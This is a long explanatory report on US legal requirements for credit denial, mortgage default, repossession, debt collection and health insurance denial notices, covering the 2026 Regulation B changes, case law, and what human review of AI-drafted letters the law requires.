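On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or Black applicants, much more than others, even if the lender didn't intend it. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice couldn't reasonably meet. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that ECOA doesn't provide for the test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new interpretation, under which a neutral factor is a problem only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule also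 narrowed two other protections, but it didn't change section 1002.9, which covers adverse action notices.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed effects claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents reply that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics is broad enough. They also cite the 1976 Senate report, in which the committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. In the same report, the committee called the notice requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. Congress wrote that requirement into the statute, so the CFPB couldn't have dismissed it as mere legislative history.

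The change makes notices less useful against unintended discrimination. Suppose a lender's model uses profession as a factor, and this leads it to refuse 300 of every 1,000 women who apply but only 150 of every 1,000 men. The refusal letters accurately give profession as the reason. Under the old text, the women could have used the gap in refusals to start a discrimination claim, and the lender would have had to justify the factor. Under the new text, the letters still identify the factor to investigate, but the women need evidence that the lender chose or used it in order to disadvantage women.

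Notices may become more important in cases of deliberate discrimination, because claims under Regulation B now depend on proof of motive. In US employment cases, a jury can treat an employer's false explanation as a sign that it is hiding a biased motive. A rejected applicant could make the same argument about a false denial letter. If a language model wrote the letter, however, the lender can answer that the false reason was a drafting error, and that may well be true. Records of the reasons the decision model produced would help settle the question.

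Complex models also make a biased motive harder to find. In a comment on the proposed rule, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked how the CFPB would identify intentional discrimination in a model with thousands of inputs. It cited an online lender that claimed a database of more than 10,000 potential variables and also collected data on how applicants behaved on its website. A letter listing four factors leaves out nearly all of those variables. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the rule, and many raised AI as a concern. In its general response to policy objections, the CFPB said that policy can't override the law.

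Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB skipped required steps, and that the appointment of its acting director makes the rule invalid. They didn't seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither suit challenges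 the notice requirement, so lenders will have to give reasons whichever side wins.

The CFPB issued another rule on 1 May 2026 that cut back the data small-business lenders must report. The dropped items included the reasons for denials, which could have helped regulators compare what lenders told applicants. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a web page on Regulation B, summarises both 2026 rules without mentioning AI or complex models.

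### What is binding now

The statute, section 1002.9 and the official interpretation of that section remain in force. Some of the circulars' positions came almost directly from these texts, while others were the CFPB's own extensions.

| The CFPB's position | Where it came from | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking the nearest phrase on the form isn't enough | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
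| The lender must disclose a real reason even if it looks irrelevant | Official interpretation | In force |
| A complex model doesn't excuse missing reasons | Inference from ECOA, which has no exception for technology | ECOA is binding; the inference is persuasive, and strong |
| The lender must be able to validate after-the-fact explanations | An endnote that cites no authority | Persuasive only |
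| "Purchasing history" is likely too vague | The CFPB's application of the word "specific" | Persuasive only |

The validation requirement is probably the easiest for a lender to contest. But the lender's reasons must still be accurate, and a lender that has never tested its explanation method will struggle to show that they are.

### Who can enforce it

The CFPB shares enforcement with other federal agencies. Bank regulators, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, are responsible for banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less in assets. The FTC and the Justice Department can also enforce some consumer finance laws, including ECOA. Since 1991 regulators have had to refer suspected patterns of discriminatory denials to the Justice Department, but they don't have to refer notices that are merely inaccurate. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration's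 attempt to halt the CFPB's funding was unlawful. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that two other judges had issued similar decisions. These rulings don't require the CFPB to prioritize denial letters.

State attorneys general can sue under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the law that created the CFPB. It's less clear whether they can use that law against a lender whose only offence is breaking ECOA. The CFPB said in 2022 that they could, then rescinded that interpretation on 15 May 2025 and took the view that states can use the act only against unfair, deceptive or abusive conduct. NCLC considers the 2022 reading correct, but a court would have to decide for itself. States can avoid the question by suing under their own laws. NCLC lists credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, and some of them allow claims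 based on discriminatory effects. Massachusetts relied partly on state law in its 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

Applicants can still sue for damages under ECOA without a circular. Terry Fischl won his appeal decades before either circular existed. But his letter was so vague that he telephoned to ask what it meant. An applicant who is told that their income is too low, when the model's decision was actually based on their profession, may never think to question the explanation because it is clear and believable.

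## Default letters, debt notices and insurance denials: required contents and the effect of a mistake

A wrong reason in a credit denial usually costs the lender little per applicant. Mistakes in other letters range from harmless to very expensive. One misworded sentence can undo the sale of a home, and a faulty repossession notice can entitle every borrower who received it to thousands of dollars.

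### Mortgage default letters

When a borrower misses mortgage payments, the lender can usually demand the whole balance, which is called acceleration, and then sell the home. The standard mortgage form from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US home loans, requires the lender to first send a warning called the notice of default and right to cure.

Paragraph 22 of the Massachusetts version requires the lender to state the default, how to cure it, a deadline at least 30 days away, and the risk of acceleration and sale. The lender must also tell borrowers that they can reinstate the loan after acceleration and bring a court action to dispute the default or raise another defence.

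*Linda Pinti & another vs. Emigrant Mortgage Company, Inc., & another* (2015), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, concerned a default letter that misstated the borrowers' right to go to court. Lesley Phillips and Linda Pinti had taken out a $160,000 mortgage on a condominium in Cambridge and missed two payments in 2009. Emigrant sent them a default letter with a 90-day deadline. The letter said they could raise their defences "in any lawsuit for foreclosure and sale", when it should have told them that they could bring a court action themselves.

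That sentence would probably have been fine in Florida, where lenders have to sue to foreclose and the standard mortgage calls for similar wording. Massachusetts lenders can foreclose without going to court. A borrower there who relied on Emigrant's letter could lose the home while waiting for a lawsuit that never came.

The court ruled 4–3 that the foreclosure sale was void, so Harold Wilion, who had bought the condominium at auction in 2012, didn't own it. Phillips and Pinti didn't have to show that the letter had misled them. The dissent attributed their delay in suing to the five bankruptcy petitions they had filed, so the letter may well not have misled them.

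The dissenting judges agreed that the letter was defective, but they would have ruled the sale voidable instead of void. A court can undo a voidable sale if it was unfair enough to the borrower, but a buyer who didn't know about the defect keeps the property. A void sale doesn't transfer ownership, no matter how many times the property is resold. The dissent cited an old case in which a borrower recovered property 19 years after a void sale. Buyers also have little chance to protect themselves, because lenders don't have to file the default letter in the public land records.

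The majority tried to limit the disruption by applying its rule only to both Phillips and Pinti and to notices sent after the decision. It also expected lenders to start recording sworn statements with a copy of the notice attached. These statements are only as reliable as the checks behind them. In the robo-signing scandal, bank staff signed foreclosure affidavits without reading them.

Even in Massachusetts, the effect of a mistake depends on where the requirement comes from. In *Schumacher* (2014), a servicer named the wrong mortgage holder in a default notice required by state statute. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a valid foreclosure didn't require strict compliance with that statute. But the court does require strict compliance with Paragraph 22, which is a term of the mortgage itself, and it restated that rule in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Marroquin*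 (2017). A federal judge applied the rule in *Paiva v. Bank of New York Mellon*, where the mortgage required the "Lender" to send the notice but Countrywide had sent it.

Some other states are more lenient. In *Green Tree Servicing v. Milam* (2015), a Florida appeals court held that substantial compliance with paragraph 22 was enough.

Massachusetts borrowers also lost a challenge to a notice that offered them more time to reinstate their loan than the mortgage did. According to the opinion in *Thompson v. JPMorgan Chase* on FindLaw, the bank's letter let them reinstate up to the foreclosure sale, while the mortgage ended that right five days earlier. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) reports that the state's highest court upheld the notice because the mortgage made its own terms subject to applicable law.

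A drafting model could easily make Emigrant's mistake. The sentence was fluent, close in meaning to the required one and suitable for another state. A reviewer reading the letter alone would probably miss the mistake, but ordinary software can find it by comparing the letter word for word with paragraph 22.

### Default letters to people who aren't in default

A default letter normally doesn't need an adverse action notice alongside it, because Regulation B excludes accounts in default. That changes if the lender's records are wrong and the borrower has been paying.

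John and Carol Schlegel had agreed to new mortgage terms with Wells Fargo. According to Midpage, a legal research site, they made the modified payments but received several default notices between July and December 2010. In the December notice, the bank demanded the entire balance and told them it had referred the loan for foreclosure. According to the law firm Orrick (2013), the Schlegels claimed that the bank had never corrected its records to show the new terms.

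In *Schlegel v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the alleged acceleration of a couple's loan was a revocation of credit. Revoking credit is adverse action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the bank owed the couple a statement of reasons, and both sides agreed that it hadn't sent one. The court took the couple's account as true because it was deciding only whether their lawsuit could continue. Justia's page on the case includes the court's summary of the decision.

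Under the ruling, not every mistaken default letter is adverse action. In a passage that the law firm Severson & Werson quotes, the court said the alleged conduct went "far beyond clerical error". The Schlegels had asked about the notices repeatedly, and the bank didn't admit the mistake until after they sued. By then, it was too late for the bank to argue that the acceleration had been unintentional.

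The underlying error was treating the loan as overdue. As with Ellen Marsh's mixed-up credit file, comparing the letter with the lender's own records wouldn't have revealed the error; a reviewer would have needed the modification agreement. The couple's complaints were another warning, and a lender could respond to such complaints by holding further letters until someone has checked the account. An automated system that keeps sending demands after a customer objects is more likely to repeat *Schlegel* than one that sends a single bad letter.

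### Repossession notices

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that US states adopt with their own changes. Section 9-614 covers the notice a lender must send before it sells a consumer's repossessed car. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Contents and Form of Notification Before Disposition of Collateral* (2025) gives a current version. Among other things, the lender must state:

- whether the sale will be public or private, with the time and place of a public sale or the date after which a private one may happen
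- whether the borrower will owe any shortfall after the sale
- a telephone number for finding out how much the borrower must pay to get the car back
- a telephone number or address for more information

The lender can use its own words, but the statute supplies a form that counts as sufficient if the lender completes it correctly. Minnesota revised the form in 2024, and the Iowa Legislature's *Contents and form of notification before disposition of collateral* (2025) contains the same form. It has ten numbered items and detailed instructions. For example, the lender includes item 1 for a public sale or item 2 for a private sale, and writes "None" in the last item if nobody else has an interest in the car. A conventional program can follow instructions like these without a language model.

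The new form comes from a package of UCC amendments that took effect in New York on 3 June 2026. According to Auto Finance News, the amendments are also in force in 31 other states and Washington, D.C. A national lender must therefore track which form each state uses. A language model that drafts the notice from its training data alone could easily mix the forms, since much of that data would predate the change.

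#### Why one template error can become a class action

A borrower can recover a minimum amount for a faulty notice even if it did no harm. The Vermont General Assembly's *Remedies for secured party's failure to comply with article* gives the standard formula for a loan as the credit service charge (roughly, interest and other finance charges) plus 10% of the principal.

Suppose a lender sends the same defective notice to 2,000 borrowers, each with a $10,000 loan and $2,500 in finance charges. Each borrower could claim at least $3,500 ($2,500 + $1,000), or at least $7 million in total. By contrast, punitive damages in an ECOA class action over defective denial letters couldn't exceed $500,000. Identical notices also make a class action easier to bring, because the court can judge the wording once for everyone.

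In Missouri, a lender whose notice doesn't comply also loses the right to collect the shortfall. Both penalties were at stake in *AmeriCredit Financial Services, Inc. vs. Nicole M. Bell*, a 2024 Missouri Court of Appeals case. Bell had borrowed $15,469 for a car, and the lender repossessed it in 2011. After selling the car, the lender sued her for $8,251.80, and she responded with a class action over its notices. The trial court found two violations, awarded the class statutory damages and barred the lender from collecting the shortfalls.

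The appeals court reversed, rejecting all six of Bell's complaints. One was that the lender had estimated its repossession expenses at $650 when they came to $557.79. The court thought an extra $92.21 was too little to discourage anyone from paying $14,507.28 to get the car back. It also accepted "after 10 days from the date of this notice" in place of a calendar date. It allowed the warning that the sale "may reduce or increase" the debt because the lender's expenses could exceed the sale price.

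The court described its standard as strict compliance, but for the amount and the warning it asked whether the mistake would keep borrowers from protecting themselves. That test is much more forgiving than the one in *Pinti*, where actual harm was irrelevant. Lenders still have good reason to use the statutory form, because the court warned that lenders who depart from it "do so at their peril", and this lender won only after nine years of litigation.

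#### When the official wording is wrong

Using the statutory form isn't always safe either. After Rachel Williams fell behind on her car loan, Honda's finance company sent her a repossession notice that copied the UCC wording on shortfalls, which stated that she would owe the difference if the auction brought in less than her debt. But a separate Massachusetts law on car loans bases the shortfall on the car's fair market value. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore found in *Rachel C. Williams v. American Honda Finance Corporation* (2018) that the notice broke the law, following an answer from the state's highest court.

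A borrower can owe more under the UCC wording than under the Massachusetts rule. Suppose someone owes $12,000 on a car with a fair market value of $10,000, and it sells at auction for $8,900. Ignoring expenses, the shortfall is $3,100 under the UCC wording and $2,000 under the Massachusetts rule. Williams didn't prove that her car had sold for too little, but the notice she received was still defective. The First Circuit left open whether Honda's good faith could reduce what it owed.

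A state appeals court later applied the same rule to notices that lenders had sent before the 2018 decision (Orrick, 2020). In *Pinti*, by contrast, the court protected most earlier mortgage foreclosures to avoid casting doubt on who owned the homes. A car lender can't assume that a court will excuse old letters because the law was unclear when the lender sent them.

A template can also conflict with the lender's own contract. The consumer law firm Flitter Milz describes a case in which a bank told borrowers to pay off their whole loan to recover their cars, although the contract let them recover the cars by catching up on missed payments. The firm values the class settlement, which included cash and the cancellation of claimed shortfalls, at over $10.65 million. The UCC form includes a similar instruction to pay the full amount and "not just the past due payments". A reviewer should check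 that instruction against the contract before approving the template.

Lenders can send a correctly worded notice at the wrong time, and checking its text wouldn't prevent that. *Bank of America Hit with Another Class Action* reports a $3.25 million settlement in 2024 over repossession notices that the bank allegedly sent too late.

### Debt collection notices

A debt collector must send consumers a validation notice, which tells them what the collector says they owe and how to dispute it. Regulation F, the CFPB's debt collection rule, generally requires the collector to provide this information in its first communication or within five days of it. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *Notice for validation of debts*.

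A debt notice must identify the collector, the consumer, the account and the current creditor. It must also state the amount owed on a reference date, list the interest, fees, payments and credits since then, and give the current total. For example, a debt of $1,200 with $60 in interest, $25 in fees and a $100 payment comes to $1,185.

Software can check that sum, but the numbers can add up even when the starting figure is wrong. The collector can choose from five reference dates, including the dates of the last statement, the last payment and the creditor's write-off of the debt. A drafting model could take the balance from one date and label it with another.

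The end of the dispute period is another likely source of error. It falls 30 days after the consumer receives the notice, and the collector may assume a delivery date at least five days after sending, not counting weekends and public holidays. If the collector sends a notice on Monday 1 June 2026, it can assume delivery on Monday 8 June, so the period ends on 8 July. A model that added 30 days to the date on the letter would print 1 July. The deadline matters because a consumer who disputes the debt in writing by then can make the collector stop collecting until it sends verification. If the consumer doesn't dispute the debt in time, the collector may treat it as valid.

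The CFPB still lists its model notice, Form B-1, as current in *Appendix B to Part 1006*. Collectors don't have to use the form, but doing so protects them from claims that their notice lacks the required information or has the wrong layout. They can change the form as long as it stays substantially similar. The protection doesn't cover disclosures on a separate page, according to the CFPB's compliance guide, *Debt Collection Rule* (2021).

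A language model could help translate debt notices. A collector may send the notice in another language, but the translation must be complete and accurate, and the consumer must also have an English version. If the collector offers a Spanish notice and the consumer asks for it, the collector must provide it. Someone who reads both languages can check a translated template once, which is easier than checking a new translation for every debt.

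Mistakes in these notices can lead to claims under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which Regulation F implements. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1692k, a consumer can recover actual damages and up to $1,000 in additional damages. In a class action, the additional damages have the same cap as punitive damages under ECOA. The collector has a defence if the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. Records showing that notices were reviewed before they were sent could help prove this defence. Lawyers who send collection letters have a separate duty to review them.

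These rules mainly cover companies that collect debts owed to others. The Schlegels also sued under the act, but that claim failed because they hadn't plausibly alleged that Wells Fargo was a debt collector.

### Health insurance denials

Most private employers' health plans must follow a federal regulation, eCFR's *Claims procedure*. When a plan denies a claim, it must give the specific reasons and the plan provisions behind them, in language the patient can understand. It must also explain how to appeal, when the appeal is due, and that the patient has a right to sue if it fails. If the patient could fix the claim by sending more information, the plan must describe what is missing and why that information is needed.

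If the plan denies treatment as medically unnecessary, it must either explain the clinical judgment, applying the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer to provide that explanation free on request. If it relied on an internal guideline, it must either identify the guideline or offer to provide it.

The risk that a language model will invent an explanation is greatest for disability benefits, where the plan must explain why it disagreed with or didn't follow the views of the claimant's doctors. If the person who denied the claim recorded no reasons, the model might produce a plausible medical argument that nobody at the plan had considered. A reviewer would need both the medical file and the decision-maker's notes to catch that.

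A plan must decide most claims for treatment already received within 30 days, most requests for advance approval within 15 days, and urgent requests within 72 hours. The 72-hour limit leaves much less time for review.

A patient rarely gets the treatment approved just because the denial notice was faulty. Under paragraph (l) of the regulation, a patient can generally go to court without finishing the plan's appeals if the plan hasn't followed the required procedures. Courts often send the claim back to the plan for another decision. That can still be expensive for the plan, and a patient who needs the treatment soon may not be able to wait.

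#### The new duty for prior authorisation

Since 2026, many other insurers have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation (approval before treatment). The rule covers private Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and children's health insurance programmes, and plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges, according to the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary CMS Final Rule on Interoperability and Prior Authorization* (2024). It therefore doesn't replace the regulation for employer plans. It also excludes drugs, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

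The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that wrote the rule, didn't define "specific reason". Manatt reports that one of CMS's examples was a reference to the plan provisions behind the denial. Without a definition, insurers have some freedom, but a bare "not medically necessary" seems hard to defend because it doesn't identify which requirement the patient failed to meet.

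The insurer sends this reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request. A doctor is more likely than a patient to notice that the reason doesn't fit the medical records, and can send the missing evidence. But a wrong but believable reason could lead the doctor to send the wrong document and lose several days. The American College of Radiology (2024) notes that most of these insurers now have seven calendar days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

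From January 2027, insurers must also provide the reason for a denial through an electronic system that connects to doctors' software, as CMS (2024) explains. An insurer could use the same record to fill in the patient's letter, which would prevent a drafting model from giving the patient a different reason. If the record is wrong, both the doctor and the patient will get the wrong reason. Some states separately require a clinician to review medical denials.

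### Drafting errors by legal effect

The table starts with the errors that can have the most serious legal effect. The effect of any mistake depends on the letter and the state.

| Error | Example | Likely legal effect | Does a fixed template prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered sentence | A mortgage letter misstates the right to go to court | Can void a Massachusetts foreclosure | Yes, if the wording is right for that state |
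| Wrong date | A mortgage letter gives 29 days to pay instead of 30 | Could also void a Massachusetts foreclosure | No, but software can calculate the date |
| Wrong clause | A repossession notice demands full payment when the borrower may catch up | Can lead to damages for every recipient | Only if the template matches the contract |
| Wrong amount | A repossession notice overstates expenses by $92.21 | A court may excuse a small error | No |
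| Invented right | A letter gives a patient longer to appeal than the plan allows | Depends on whether the sender honours it | Yes, if the template states the right correctly |

None of these courts ruled on the 29-day example, but the 30-day minimum is in the same paragraph that Emigrant had to follow strictly. A wrong amount could matter more than it did in *Bell* if it led a borrower to give up on keeping the car. *Thompson* doesn't establish that invented rights are harmless, because the mortgage in that case permitted the longer deadline. If an AI-drafted denial gives a patient 240 days to appeal instead of 180, the simplest remedy is for the plan to accept the late appeal. A mortgage lender can't correct a mistake as easily once it has sold the home to someone else.

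Fixed wording is therefore better than free drafting for legal rights and required warnings. The lender needs an approved version for each state and contract. Amounts and dates should come from account records and ordinary calculations, and a reviewer should check unusual cases against the original documents. The case for using language models is stronger for medical denials, where the plan may have to explain how its rules apply to one patient's condition.

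## When the law requires a person to review, and what counts as review

US credit law requires denial letters to be accurate, but it has no general rule that a person must read them before they are sent. ECOA and Regulation B govern the content and timing of a notice, so a lender whose letters always met those requirements could comply without anyone reading them.

Duties to review come from other laws, and most of these duties apply to the decision rather than the letter. Many also apply only after the consumer has received the letter and complained. A lender can therefore employ reviewers, follow every review rule that applies to it, and still send letters that nobody has compared with the reasons for the decision.

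### Error defences

Regulation B doesn't treat a faulty notice as a violation if the fault was an "inadvertent error". Section 1002.2(s) defines this as a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the creditor can show was unintentional and happened despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". The CFPB's official interpretation gives calculation errors, computer malfunctions and printing errors as examples and excludes errors of legal judgment. Under section 1002.16(c), a creditor that discovers an inadvertent error in a notice must correct it as soon as possible.

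Suppose Ellen Marsh's lender denies her application because of her card balances, and the drafting model changes the reason to "late payments on your credit card". The lender would call this an electronic error, arguing that software produced it, nobody at the lender intended it, and the same mistake by a typist would be a clerical error.

Marsh's lawyer would answer that the software did not malfunction, because a language model works the same way when it invents a late payment as when it gives the correct reason. The lender also knew about this weakness when it bought the software, so the mistake was a foreseeable result of a business choice.

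No court seems to have ruled on the question. The lender probably has the better argument about the word "electronic", because the definition doesn't require the error to be surprising. But the lender would still have to show that its procedures were reasonable, which is harder if it knew the model invented things.

What counts as reasonable presumably depends on cost. If a lender sends 20,000 denials a year, 40 of which contain an invented reason, and an automatic comparison with the reason codes catches 30 of them for almost nothing, a lender that skipped the comparison would have a weak defence. Having someone read every letter for two minutes would take about 667 hours and catch at most 10 more. A court might well not expect that, although the lender would need to read a sample to know that the comparison had missed 10 errors rather than 500.

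The defence is weaker if the lender never gives the drafting model the reasons. The models that Geng and colleagues tested mostly guessed wrong without them, so leaving a model to guess can hardly count as a procedure adapted to avoid such errors.

Debt collectors have a similar defence for a "bona fide error" under 15 U.S.C. § 1692k(c). In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the defence doesn't cover a collector's misreading of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act. The Court thought the procedures required for the defence were regular, orderly steps to avoid mistakes such as stating the wrong amount.

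AI drafting makes it harder to tell legal mistakes from clerical ones. For example, a debt notice might give the wrong dispute deadline because the model counted from the date on the letter. If the collector believed this was the correct way to count, it made a legal mistake. If it supplied the right rule and the model didn't apply it, the collector has a better claim to the defence. If it supplied no rule and let the model work out the deadline, it is hard to say whose legal judgment was wrong, but the collector would probably lose anyway because it had no procedure.

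Courts have also rejected the defence when a collector simply trusted someone else's data. In *Reichert v. National Credit Systems* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a collector couldn't rely on its client's record of supplying accurate figures, and the Eleventh Circuit took a similar view in *Owen v. I.C. System* (2011). A collector that relies on a software company's assurance that its model is accurate could expect courts to reject the defence too.

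### Letters from lawyers

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits a collector from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer. Courts have turned this into a duty to review, known as the meaningful-involvement doctrine.

In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), the Second Circuit held that a series of collection letters to Christ Clomon was misleading because the letters implied that a lawyer had formed an opinion about her case. Clomon owed $9.42 for a magazine subscription, and the letters bore the printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the collection agency. Jackson had approved the form letters and the general procedure for sending them, but he hadn't looked at Clomon's file or decided that she should get a letter. The agency sent about a million letters a year in his name.

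A lawyer who approves a drafting model's instructions and lets it write to debtors is in much the same position as Jackson, except that Jackson had read the wording Clomon received.

A law firm can avoid the duty to review by correcting the impression that an attorney reviewed the letter. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the Second Circuit accepted a letter on a firm's letterhead because it stated that no attorney had personally reviewed the account. Other courts have been less willing to accept a disclaimer printed on the back. The doctrine therefore protects people from a false belief about who reviewed the letter, but does little for someone whose letter doesn't claim that an attorney reviewed it.

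*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014) is the best-known case on how much review is enough. It concerned a court complaint to collect a debt, rather than a letter. Software and non-lawyer staff had prepared the complaint, and the lawyer who signed it spent about four seconds on it. He reviewed 673 complaints that day. A federal judge in New Jersey ruled that filing the complaint had falsely implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved.

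The judge didn't set a minimum review time. In 2016 the Third Circuit vacated the judgment and sent the case back for a ruling on whether Daniel Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows someone to sue in federal court. The district judge decided in 2017 that he had. The Third Circuit hadn't addressed whether four seconds was too short, so *Bock* is a useful example of a court examining a review closely, but it doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder for people to sue over a violation that did them no concrete harm.

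Time spent is a crude test of review. Four seconds is too short to read a complaint, let alone a file, but a lawyer could spend ten minutes on a draft without opening the account records.

### Medical denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software in utilisation review, the process of deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

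Other states have passed narrower or differently worded laws:

- Texas prohibits the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though software may help with administrative work.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Nebraska doesn't allow AI to be the sole basis for such a denial.

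Colorado's HB 26-1139, a law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy, because a clinician who glances at the software's recommendation gives the insurer a second basis for the denial. Arizona's wording addresses the problem better. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time, so a state would have to argue from the standard itself that the 1.2 seconds per case reported at Cigna was too short.

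Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before the plan denies it on medical grounds. The federal regulation for employer health plans requires the plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. State laws like SB 1120 generally can't require that earlier review in plans where the employer pays claims itself, because federal law displaces state insurance regulation of those plans.

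These rules are the closest US law comes to a general requirement of human review before a consumer is told of an adverse decision, but they govern who makes the decision. A doctor might refuse a scan because the patient hasn't tried physiotherapy, and a drafting model might then write in the notice that the scan was experimental. The doctor has done everything SB 1120 requires, but the patient will argue the wrong point on appeal.

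An older California rule reduces this risk. When an insurer writes to a treating doctor to deny a request, the letter must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. That professional has some reason to care whether the letter is accurate, and the doctor can call to check.

### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions, on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader 2024 law on AI and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in lending, insurance, housing, jobs, education, health care and public benefits. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, it drops the conditional exemptions that the 2024 law gave some federally regulated companies, so more lenders will have to comply.

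The law uses the term "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) for software that processes personal data and produces output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. If the output "materially influences" an important decision and the decision goes against the consumer, the business must send a disclosure within 30 days. The consumer can then ask for a meaningful human review.

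The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the review has to pass a four-part test:

1. The reviewer considers relevant primary evidence that is available.
2. The reviewer has training for the task.
3. The reviewer doesn't default to the software's output.
4. The reviewer has enough information to understand the output, including its intended use, its limitations, the types of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

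This is a demanding standard. Under the first part, someone checking Marsh's denial would have to examine the records behind the score of 83. Under the fourth, the lender has to be able to tell its reviewer which factors mattered, which it can't do if nobody understands the model.

But the business only has to provide the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute doesn't define. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, lists seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the business. The business would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. It would start at a disadvantage if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing. A $9,000 car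 loan probably isn't in that category, so Marsh's lender could more easily argue that a review was unreasonable.

#### Denial letters that already follow federal law

In Colorado, a creditor that sends an ECOA notice complies with the state's disclosure rules if that notice "also satisfies" them. Read literally, this lets the lender send one notice instead of two, but the notice must still meet all the state's disclosure rules. The August draft is more lenient. Under it, a federal notice would be enough if it also told the applicant how to get details about the software and how to ask for correction or human review. The state's own rules on describing the principal reasons wouldn't apply, so ECOA would still govern the accuracy of the reasons given for a credit denial.

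The deadlines can still differ. If Marsh's lender offers her $5,000 instead of $9,000, Regulation B gives it 90 days to send a notice, and it doesn't have to send one if she accepts. Colorado's 30 days run from the decision, and the state defines an adverse outcome to include one that "materially reduces" access to a service. A smaller loan could qualify, and the lender would then owe her a disclosure even if she accepted the offer.

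Colorado's law also covers some decisions that ECOA's notice rules don't, such as action on accounts in default. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses software to decide which overdue credit card debts to send to collections. The bank doesn't owe the customer an ECOA notice, so it has to send a Colorado disclosure with the principal reason for its decision.

#### Whether the law covers the drafting model

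Two exclusions in the statute matter for letters. The definition of ADMT excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" for tasks such as drafting, translating or summarising information that a person will then review in administrative work. The list of routine activities that don't count as important decisions includes "communication of decisions", as long as the activity doesn't influence the outcome.

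The drafting exclusion applies only if an individual is using the tool and the purpose is human review. A program that writes and mails letters without anyone looking at them doesn't seem to meet either condition. A lender might assume from this that it must have someone read the drafts.

It probably doesn't need to, because of the other exclusion and the structure of the law. The duties apply only to software that affects the outcome of a decision. If a scorecard has already refused Marsh, a language model that writes the letter can't change that, whether or not anyone reads its work. The most likely result is that the law covers the decision model and leaves out the drafting model in three of the four set-ups described at the start:

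| Set-up | Is the letter-writing software covered? |
|---|---|
| Fixed template with reason codes | No |
| Language model turns attributions into prose | Probably not |
| Language model reads the file and works out reasons after the decision | Probably not |
| Agent decides, writes and sends | Yes, because it also makes the decision |

The answer for the third set-up changes if the language model recommends the outcome as well as explaining it, as Nevada's unemployment system does. A Colorado agency with the same system would have to treat it as covered if the recommendation affected the ruling.

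The exclusion makes sense for a law about unfair decisions, but it leaves consumers with an odd set of rights. Marsh could learn the name, version and developer of the scorecard used to refuse her, but she would have no right to learn that a different program had worded the letter. If that program put the wrong reason in the letter, the human review she requested would be of the refusal, and the reviewer could confirm it without comparing the letter with the scorecard.

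The August draft does regulate the letter itself. Disclosures would have to be accurate and not misleading, and a business that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for its decision wouldn't comply. This resembles the CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular, but the draft makes an exception for ECOA notices, so the requirement would matter less for credit denials than for other decisions, such as a landlord's refusal.

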